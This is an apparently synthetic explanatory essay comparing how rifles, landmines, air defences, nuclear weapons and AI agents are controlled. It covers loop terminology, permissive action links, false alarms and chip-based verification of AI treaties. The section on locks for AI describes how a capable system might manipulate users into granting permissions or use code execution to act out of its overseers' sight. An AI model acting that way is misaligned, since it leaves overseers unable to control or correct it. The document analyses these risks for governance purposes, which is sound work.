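# Controlling dangerous technologies that act by themselves and those that need a person to use them

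## Weapons that wait for a person and systems that act by themselves

Governments, armies and companies use laws, locks, procedures and technical limits to try to prevent unwanted harm from weapons and other hazardous systems. Many of these controls were developed for operator-dependent weapons, which do no harm until a person decides on a particular use and carries it out. A rifle, for example, can lie in a cupboard for fifty years without hurting anyone, and whoever fires it chooses the target and the moment.

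Once someone switches it on, an autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Landmines, some air defences and many AI agents fit this description. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to help them understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An agent free to choose its own steps might plan the reading, search the web, download data, write code to analyse it and draft a report, without the user choosing any of those actions individually.

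Rules on how people may use a weapon work only while a person still has something to decide. A person with a rifle can decide until the shot is fired, but with other technologies the chance to decide can end much earlier.

### Where a person can decide

A person can make up to six decisions between the design of a technology and the harm it might do: whether to build it, whether to acquire it, whether to switch it on, what it should act against, whether a given action goes ahead, and whether to stop it. A British working paper from 2018, listed by the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, is similarly about "human machine touchpoints" in the development of weapons and in targeting.

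| Decision | Rifle | Landmine | Air-defence battery in automatic mode | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acquire it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch it on | Yes, by loading it | Yes, by laying and arming it | Yes, by selecting the mode | Yes, by giving it a goal |
| Choose the target | Yes | No, only the place | No, only the kind of target | In part: the goal, not each step |
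| Approve the action | Yes, by pulling the trigger | No | No | Depends on the settings |
| Stop it | Not after the shot | Only by disarming or clearing it | Yes, but perhaps too late for a given shot | Yes, if someone is watching |

Even the rifle lacks one of the six, because nobody can call back a bullet. This hardly matters, because the effect follows the decision so quickly. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) note in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that projectiles have worked this way since the sling, and that only recent guided weapons with communications links let anyone redirect or abort a shot in flight.

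A soldier chooses where to lay a landmine, but a footstep sets it off, perhaps years later. (With a command-detonated mine, a soldier still decides when to fire, as with a rifle.) Once a footstep-triggered mine is laid, any remaining control depends on knowing where it is. Scharre and Horowitz add that this requires accurate records and holding the ground, both of which an army can lose.

In automatic mode, an air-defence battery such as the American Patriot fires at incoming objects that match rules its designers and operators set beforehand. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences of this general type, which are meant for attacks that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The crew can see what the system is engaging and can halt it. They may be too late to stop a mistaken shot, but they can prevent the next one. Because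 they sit beside the equipment, they can also physically disable it if the software fails.

Whether a person must approve an AI agent's actions depends on a setting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew on nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a piece of code. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, although Claude did the classifying and could see only part of each customer's system. The study also looked at Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at that time asked its user to approve each action by default. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners,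 relying on their ability to step in instead of approving each action beforehand.

The default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans send each action to an automated check, which blocks those it classes as dangerous. The agent goes back to asking its user after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. In October the company said that most other Claude apps would follow. It argued that users had been approving 97% of requests for permission anyway, many of them presumably by reflex. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. These are a company's figures about its own product, and a high approval rate could also mean that most commands were harmless. Still, the gap suggests that people use their judgement more when deciding on a course of action than when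 approving one command after another.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous systems use three phrases to describe a person's role in an action. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person approves the action. A human is on the loop if the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. A human is out of the loop if no person can approve or stop the individual action in time.

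The words "in time" settle some cases on which authors differ. Scharre and Horowitz place air defences on the loop because a crew supervises and can halt them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, uses nearly the same three categories but treats a weapon as effectively out of the loop when supervision is very limited. Both descriptions can apply to the same battery. If a missile launches before anyone has understood what is on the screen, the crew was on the loop for the battery's operation as a whole but out of it for that missile.

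These terms change meaning a little when researchers apply them to software. In the scheme from *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), a human is off the loop when the AI informs them after it has acted. That notice is useful only if someone can still undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a separate question from approval, because a person can approve an irreversible action and an agent can act without approval in ways that are easily reversed. Anthropic's February study classed only 0.8% of the actions it sampled as irreversible, giving an email to a customer as an example. For most of the rest, a person who learns of a mistake afterwards may still be able to fix it.

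A more basic objection comes from DiNapoli (2026), who accepts in *The End of the Loop* that the loop helped in discussing simpler, linear systems, but thinks that it no longer suits complex ones and that it gives people a certain comfort about human accountability. The criticism seems fair, because a label such as "in the loop" describes one action at one moment, while an agent may take hundreds of actions whose combined effect nobody approved. The label also doesn't measure how much the person approving an action understood. That concern is behind "meaningful human control", the demand that people have enough understanding, time and power over a system to be responsible for what it does. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, divide this into informed decisions, sufficient information, and proper design, testing and training. The three loop phrases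 are still useful for the narrower job of recording whether anyone could have prevented a particular action.

### Four kinds of control

Supply control limits who can obtain a technology by restricting the materials or equipment needed to make it. It targets the building and acquiring of weapons, so it can work equally well for a rifle and for a machine that fires by itself, provided that those inputs are scarce and hard to hide. It does little once someone has the finished weapon.

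Authorisation control is a lock or rule that prevents use until a designated person permits it. Permission can be required to switch a system on, to choose a target or to take each action, and the strength of the control depends heavily on which. For example, a lock on an air-defence battery's automatic mode lets an officer decide whether the mode runs, but not whether to fire each shot that follows.

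A stop mechanism halts a system after it has started. It helps only if a person or device notices that something is going wrong while there is still harm to prevent.

A pre-set limit is a bound on place, time, target, amount or permission that people fix before a system runs. It holds without a further human decision, so it is the natural choice for systems that act faster than people can follow. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate the effect of such a limit with two anti-radar weapons. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Israeli Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to circle and search. A weapon that searches in this way need not have a better sensor or program than one that flies straight at its target. The HARM's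 short flight time forces a person to choose the target, because anyone who fires it without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it. The user of a Harpy chooses only an area and a class of target, and the weapon selects the particular radar.

Developers can limit what an AI agent can do by restricting its permissions. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator. It could run all day without supervision and do very little harm to anyone.

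### Acting without approval, behaving unpredictably, spreading

A technology can act without approval, behave unpredictably or spread after release, and it can have any of these properties without the others. People often use "autonomous" for machines that surprise their makers or escape their control, even if those machines act only with approval.

A landmine is very predictable because it stays in place and responds to pressure. Scharre and Horowitz observe that discussions of autonomous weapons generally leave mines out for this reason, even though no person approves the explosion. Their counter-example is a sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes. The torpedo pursues a target that no person selected, which gives the mine a freedom of movement that ordinary mines lack. Neither kind of mine needs artificial intelligence. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, explained in November 2026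 that some autonomous weapons work without it, though adding it may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

A system that never acts alone can also be unpredictable. A large AI model may propose something that nobody expected, even if it can't carry out any step without its user's approval.

Pathogens and computer worms spread by themselves. A person may release a pathogen, but it then multiplies and passes from host to host without anyone steering it. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs how one worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft database software, starting on 25 January 2003. The program was 376 bytes long and did little more than send itself to random internet addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected machines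 doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines with the flaw, at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines.

Slammer's early growth was largely predictable, following the standard curve for a worm of its kind until it ran short of network capacity. But it infected too many machines too quickly for people to stop it. Many sites began filtering out its traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues call a quick response. The filters relieved the networks but did not limit the infection, because even the earliest came long after almost every vulnerable machine had caught it. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

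Each property weakens different controls. If a system acts without approval, no one can refuse an individual action, so authorisation has to happen earlier. Unpredictability makes it hard to write limits that depend on foreseeing what the system will try, but it has less effect on limits on what the system can reach. The agent with only a calculator, for example, is safe however strangely it behaves. Spread weakens stop mechanisms most, since switching off one copy leaves the others running. It also weakens supply control, because the technology makes more of itself.

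### Autonomy belongs to functions

Machines act by themselves to different degrees, and the same machine may perform some functions by itself but not others. A car may drive itself to an address its passenger chose. A military drone may plan its route and avoid threats without help but still need a person's approval to fire. Scharre and Horowitz describe air combat beyond visual range, in which a computer identifies the possible target and the pilot never sees even a picture of it. Although nearly every stage involves automation, the pilot decides which aircraft to attack, based on radar data and other signals. The missile then homes in by itself, sometimes with no way to recall it.

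The same holds for software. In their example, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request constant and vary only the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and waits. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over any part of the work. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over, and an observer can do little except switch the agent off. Because the agent is equally capable in all five versions, they treat autonomy as a developer's decision rather than a by-product of a better model.

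Asking whether a system was under human control is therefore too coarse. Administrators decided to filter Slammer's traffic, which helped the networks, but the decision that could have kept a machine free of the worm was whether to install Microsoft's patch, and by then it was too late for that. An assessment of any control, on a weapon or a program, needs to establish which human decision the control depended on and whether anyone could still make it.

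## Nuclear launch control: locks, codes and two-person rules

A nuclear warhead, like a rifle, needs a person to use it, but governments have placed far more controls on the decision to use a warhead. Those controls must ensure that the weapon always works when the proper authority orders its use and never works otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma.

The requirements conflict because nearly anything that makes unauthorised use harder also adds a step that can go wrong in authorised use. A lock can jam, and the only officer who knows the code may be dead or out of contact. Nuclear deterrence makes the "always" requirement unusually strict, since a threat to retaliate is credible only if the weapons still work after the enemy has struck. American command systems must operate at all times, including during and after an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's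 *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. At the start of the 1960s the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first.

### The president, the order and the crew

In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the president may ask military advisers for their views, but the advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. The president does not need the agreement of the advisers or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. This control therefore restricts who can order a nuclear strike but does not prevent the president from making a bad decision.

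The next step is authentication, which establishes that the order came from the president. A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, known as the "football", that holds prepared attack plans, and the president proves his or her identity with a personal code. According to the Congressional Research Service, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and make sure that the president was fully informed. The same briefing cites General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, who wrote that service members must follow orders that are legal and come from a competent authority. An officer could therefore, in principle, refuse an illegal order. But authentication does not show whether an order is legal, so the officer would have to judge within minutes whether the strike was necessary, proportionate and aimed at lawful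 targets.

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present for any task that gives access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. In the underground control centres for American Minuteman missiles, two officers check an incoming order against codes they hold and then turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects well against one officer who is malicious, unwell or mistaken. It gives much less protection if the two agree to break the rules, and none if both correctly obey a genuine order that rests on a false warning. It applies to the people who handle and launch the weapons but not to the president, who decides alone whether to use them.

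### Permissive action links

All of these controls depend on people following procedure. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a warhead from being armed, so it works even when the people holding the weapon ignore the rules. The United States developed it because it had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, including missiles in Turkey and Italy and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin lists enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among those the lock guards against, and his slides mark allies as the original motive (Bellovin, 2004). He says the device was first called the "Prohibited Action Link". The first word was changed to "Permissive" because officers disliked a name that suggested a ban on using their weapons.

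President Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It came with an analysis by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four possible aims in order of technical difficulty:

1. to stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
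4. to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures already met the first aim at least in part. The fourth could not be met until engineers could build a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorised use by the troops holding the weapons. He left the legal and political question aside.

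Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that made the weapon operable only after receiving a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would get a stopgap, a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes built to destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon he called a particularly difficult problem because it was so small and likely to be so near the front. Kennedy chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options. It covered American as well as allied forces and would cost about $23 million. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the government's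 highest priority.

Wiesner's answer to the always/never dilemma was to make the balance adjustable by letting any level of command hold the code to the lock. If a distant headquarters held it, the weapon would be useless until a message got through, which he described as a problem of communication and management. If circumstances demanded, headquarters could release the code to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be exactly as ready as it was before the lock was fitted. The protection therefore depends on who has the code, and a government can remove that protection in a crisis without changing the hardware. Wiesner also mentioned using different codes for different weapons, so that releasing one need not unlock them all.

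Later locks seem to be much harder to defeat, though the details are secret. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing one should be about as complex as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Even with a perfect lock, a thief who stole a warhead would have the nuclear material inside it, so other controls have to protect that material. A lock also cannot prevent a deliberate or mistaken launch by the proper authority, because the code would arrive with the order.

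### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The data came from a training tape that had somehow fed a simulated attack into the live warning system, and the same picture appeared at other command centres. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Officers meanwhile checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, found no sign of an attack, and concluded within about six minutes that the warning was false.

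On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite-warning centre outside Moscow when the system showed one missile launch from the United States and then four more. His job was to report to his superiors, who would inform the leadership; he could not launch anything himself. He reported a malfunction. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Staff watching the satellite pictures also could not see a missile. Ground radar would have been the best check, but it could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, and he had to report before then. The radar later showed nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

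These two cases are very weak evidence of how reliably human judgement prevents nuclear war, though people often cite them, and Petrov's above all, as proof that it does. They are also a biased sample, because a false alarm that ended in a nuclear exchange might have left nobody to write its history. Petrov said that he had been far from certain and that colleagues with a purely military training would probably have reported an attack. Such a report might not have led to war, since the leadership would still have had to decide and the radar would still have been blank. People also sometimes trust an automated system when it is wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that in 2003 the crew of an American missile-defence system had a minute to override it but trusted it, and it shot down a British plane.

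Even if this objection is right, a machine programmed to launch whenever its warning display showed an attack would have launched in both 1979 and 1983, because the warning systems were wrong both times. This holds even if people are only moderately reliable. In 1979, people had time to compare the warning with a second source of evidence, and a well-designed program could have done the same. In 1983, the second source was not yet available, and Petrov relied on a general sense of what a real attack would look like, which is harder to program in advance.

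People need time to decide whether to launch, and a law that reserves the decision for them cannot provide it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), command systems have traditionally left about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, but manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten minutes because sensors detect them much later in their flight.

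### Perimeter

The Soviet Union worried about the "always" half of the dilemma as well. A surprise American attack might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, a system often called "Dead Hand", to make sure an order would still reach the missiles. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that this could have been stabilising, because leaders who receive an ambiguous warning feel pressure to use their weapons before they lose them, and a guaranteed second strike relieves that pressure by allowing them to wait.

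Accounts differ on how much of the Soviet Perimeter system is automated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes it as automated, with little chance of an override once triggered. Iskander Rehman, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, calls it semi-automated and says it was designed to bypass the normal layers of command and pass authority downward if a nuclear strike cut off the leadership. The journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which *Multi-Agent Risks* cites, is closer to Rehman's account. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but kept a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. The leadership would first have to activate the system. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the crew lost contact with the leadership, the officers could launch command rockets, which would broadcast the launch order to the remaining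 missiles.

The system's existence and purpose are well established. The crew's role is less certain, because the evidence comes largely from former Soviet insiders and Russia has not published how the system works today. Rehman says only that Moscow has "reportedly" kept it. If Hoffman is right, a human was in the loop, but this fell well short of meaningful human control, because the officers would have been deciding with almost no information and no superior to ask, under conditions chosen to make retaliation likely.

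### Pledges of human control

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress included a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

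Neither commitment required giving up much. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi could agree so easily because no political leader, least of all an authoritarian one, would hand over the most important decision of a lifetime to AI. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* contrasts nuclear weapons with conventional ones, where faster automated responses can win battles and states have little reason to give them up.

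The argument about leaders is persuasive when a leader expects to be alive and in contact with the armed forces. Perimeter was meant for cases where neither is true. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a strike would follow "automatically and immediately". That may describe standing orders to officers rather than a computer, but either would take the decision away from the leader at that point. Rehman adds that some American analysts want the United States to build an AI-enabled "dead hand", and that Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and has shown willingness to deploy it as a fully autonomous system.

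Since the 2024 statement, officials have become more specific about what AI will do in nuclear command than about what it won't do. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" in nuclear command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and few of them are involved in giving the final order. AI could filter satellite warnings or rank the president's options, and every launch would still need a human decision.

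The pledges do not settle whether such uses are acceptable. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, whom Rehman quotes, says it is often unclear whether keeping a human in the loop applies to assessing early-warning information or recommending targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) takes the strictest position. It recommends banning AI from making launch decisions, even under human oversight, and either banning AI advice on nuclear strategy or limiting it in precise technical terms. A ban on advice would be hard to apply to warning systems that already process sensor data by computer, so its effect would depend largely on how it distinguished processing from advice.

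AI advice is dangerous because the president may have little else to go on. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association fears that commanders under pressure will choose from options generated by an algorithm, and that automation bias will make them trust it too readily. By September 2026 there was a growing international consensus that machines must not replace human judgement in a nuclear launch, and Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts had issued an appeal in Rome in July. But there was still no agreed definition, common rules or means of holding a government to account. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the nuclear-armed states have not even held sustained discussions on how each would put the principle into practice.

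Verification would be difficult even if governments were willing. Inspectors can count missiles, but a launch system that waits for a person may look the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software change could turn one into the other after the inspectors had left. Kimball proposes regular reports by military officials on their use of AI, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks are pre-set limits, so unlike the pledges, they could work without anyone remembering a promise during a crisis, but a rival would still have to trust that they were switched on.

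### Permissive action links for AI

Some researchers have asked whether AI could have a technical lock like the one on a nuclear warhead. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, discussed "permissive action links for AI" in a 2024 study of how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, summarises Ding's main finding that sharing a more complex safety technology takes closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An AI lock that depended on the details of a particular model would therefore be hard to share with a rival.

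RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the same history as a reason to cooperate, since a country is safer if its competitors can control their own systems. But helping to make Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable, so RAND suggests that it may be wiser to avoid technical matters and work on subjects such as incident reporting.

A lock for AI can't be shared until someone decides what it would secure. A coded lock works on a warhead because the warhead is inert without the code. An AI model is also inert while it is only a file on a disk, so a developer could encrypt the file and divide the key between two people. This would control who can start the model, provided no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. Once the model is running, the encryption has no further effect on what it does.

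The closer equivalent is to lock something that the model needs for a particular action. Suppose a company's AI agent prepares payments to suppliers. The bank's computers reject any payment without a digital signature, whatever the agent does, and the signing key is on a separate device that an employee has to unlock. The agent can read invoices and fill in the forms, but it can't pay anyone without the employee. If the agent held the key and was only told to ask before paying, the control would be much weaker, because the agent could pay without asking.

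An agent's connection to outside systems can be locked in a similar way. The agent might work on a computer with no internet access until a person opens a connection to one named service for an hour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes technical access from permission. For example, a system may be able to reach a social media site and have permission to read posts but not to publish them. The playbook recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires. Permission to run any code on a machine is especially risky because the system can then act without its overseer's knowledge, which in practice takes the human out of the loop. This permission may also let the agent find stored passwords or open new connections, so it can unlock many systems, whereas a weapon's code unlocks only that weapon.

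Wiesner's point about where the code is held applies here too. When a credential works for only one payment, the employee's approval covers only that payment, whereas a permanent credential stored with the agent is like the combination released to the custodian in the field. There is similar pressure to release the credential, because an agent that has to wait for a person at three in the morning may fail at an urgent task.

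The biggest weakness in the comparison with AI is that a warhead cannot try to get hold of its own code. Rehman observes that nuclear security is ultimately a matter of controlling people, while AI safety must also control a system that might outwit its creators. The *Playbook* warns that a highly capable system could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it further permissions. The lock would then work as designed, but the person with the key would open it. Requiring two people to approve the most dangerous permissions would help if the system had misled only one of them, but much less if both relied on a summary that the system had written.

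## Proposals to govern AI like nuclear material

Controls on a country without warheads have to start with the material that a warhead needs, because there are no weapons to lock. A nuclear explosive requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so a country has to concentrate this isotope, usually in centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactors, and a country then has to separate it from the spent fuel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes getting this material as the hardest step in making a bomb, with design and assembly relatively simple. Several prominent people have proposed similar controls for AI, and some researchers would control advanced computer chips the way uranium is controlled.

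### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. They may still run reactors, but the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if rearranged. These states therefore tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and give it the floor plans of their nuclear facilities. Inspectors check these declarations by counting and weighing containers and sending samples to laboratories. They also fit seals and cameras so that they do not have to remeasure stored material at every visit.

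Baker argues that even a false declaration is useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria, for example, said it bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was "very likely" a secret reactor.

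The IAEA's basic unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of that isotope. The agency also estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to make metal bomb components from plutonium metal, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. The amount and the time determine how often inspectors need to visit.

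George Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed to build a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Its member states have been reluctant to provide the money for this, so the IAEA's figure depends on its budget as well as on physics.

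This accounting has worked well at the sites inspectors knew about. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the agency's standard agreement. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under the same agreement without the agency noticing. Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to declared ones and was discovered only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) treat Iraq as the only exception to an extraordinarily successful record, which seems generous.

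Since 1997 states have been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Baker knows of no major failure under it. However, he knows of only one state, Iran, that appeared to pursue a weapon while it applied, so the protocol has had little testing.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives special status to the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China. In those five states, the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions for 2024 covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the two leading AI powers. A better precedent for that problem is the set of treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later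 Russia, inspected each other's missiles.

### Chips as the scarce input

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have all pointed to the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. In her review of the nuclear analogy, Hatz finds that advocates variously want such a body to set safety standards, carry out research, inspect developers or help states cooperate. She also describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan in which member states would regulate their own advanced developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from non-member states.

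Inspectors need something they can count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the three technical inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who has a published algorithm can pass it on at almost no cost and still have it. A chip can't be shared this way, because nobody else can use it while one company is using its full capacity, and whoever possesses it can disconnect everyone else.

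Chips are also easy to measure and, in large numbers, hard to hide. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of them, in data centres that can draw more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Very few companies can produce the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods on the main international export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

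Sastry and colleagues argue for controlling training, even though the harm comes from use, because training is much easier to detect. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, so nobody could reliably find every computer running one. They expect governments to regulate use as well but don't think that would be enough against the most severe risks.

One paper's suggestions include an international register of chips, compulsory reports of large training runs, and a rule that a risky run can start only if several parties agree, similar to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The paper's many co-authors disagree about which further measures are desirable.

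People who propose governing AI chips like uranium acknowledge that the comparison is inexact. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find them. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and can be reused to train or run another model.

### Checking a training run

If two countries agreed to stop training any large model once it reached a certain score on a test of offensive hacking, one of Baker's examples, each would want proof that the other was complying. Baker proposes using chips with a built-in means of verification, such as an activity log that reveals tampering. Each country would declare where its advanced chips are. Inspectors would visit the data centres to confirm that the chips are there and that nobody has altered the logging mechanism, much as nuclear inspectors check the seals on plutonium containers.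 The logs would then help establish whether a training run broke the rule. Baker applies this only to training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and he relies on a technical design by Yonadav Shavit that still needed development.

He then takes the objections that nuclear negotiators had to overcome and asks whether chips would raise worse ones:

- **Secrecy.** Companies and armies would worry about spies, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, soft covers over the front of an opened missile let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design.
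- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.
- **Lack of precedent.** The first IAEA inspections covered only research reactors, at a time when governments would have rejected unannounced visits as an attack on their sovereignty. The agency's powers grew as states got used to them.

Baker concludes that verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as verification that has already succeeded. This depends on developing affordable inspection methods that protect secrets and on setting up a limited system early that states can later extend. He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, which such a treaty would presumably cover.

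The argument is sensible, but it shows only that the obstacles could become manageable. Baker himself says that states are probably less willing to pay for AI verification because they give AI security a lower priority. A chip treaty would also share the IAEA's old weakness in detecting secret sites. Sastry and colleagues note that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, although they know of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way. Even when a data centre is visible, observers cannot tell from outside which models it holds.

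Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

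They are writing about military AI, and their point doesn't undermine Baker's method, because a chip log could still show how much computing a training run used. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to what the model will do. A stock of plutonium gives a fairly good idea of how many bombs a state could build, whereas two models trained with the same amount of computing might behave very differently.

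Another way to verify an agreement is to rely less on hardware and more on access to the companies. AI Frontiers, the magazine that published *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), has also published a proposal for the United States and China to give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies, without waiting for futuristic technology. Auditors could ask about things that chip logs don't record, but they would still depend on companies to show them everything relevant.

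### Hatz's review of 43 studies

Researchers have also drawn on nuclear history for purposes other than chip controls. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works, then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew lessons from the nuclear field.

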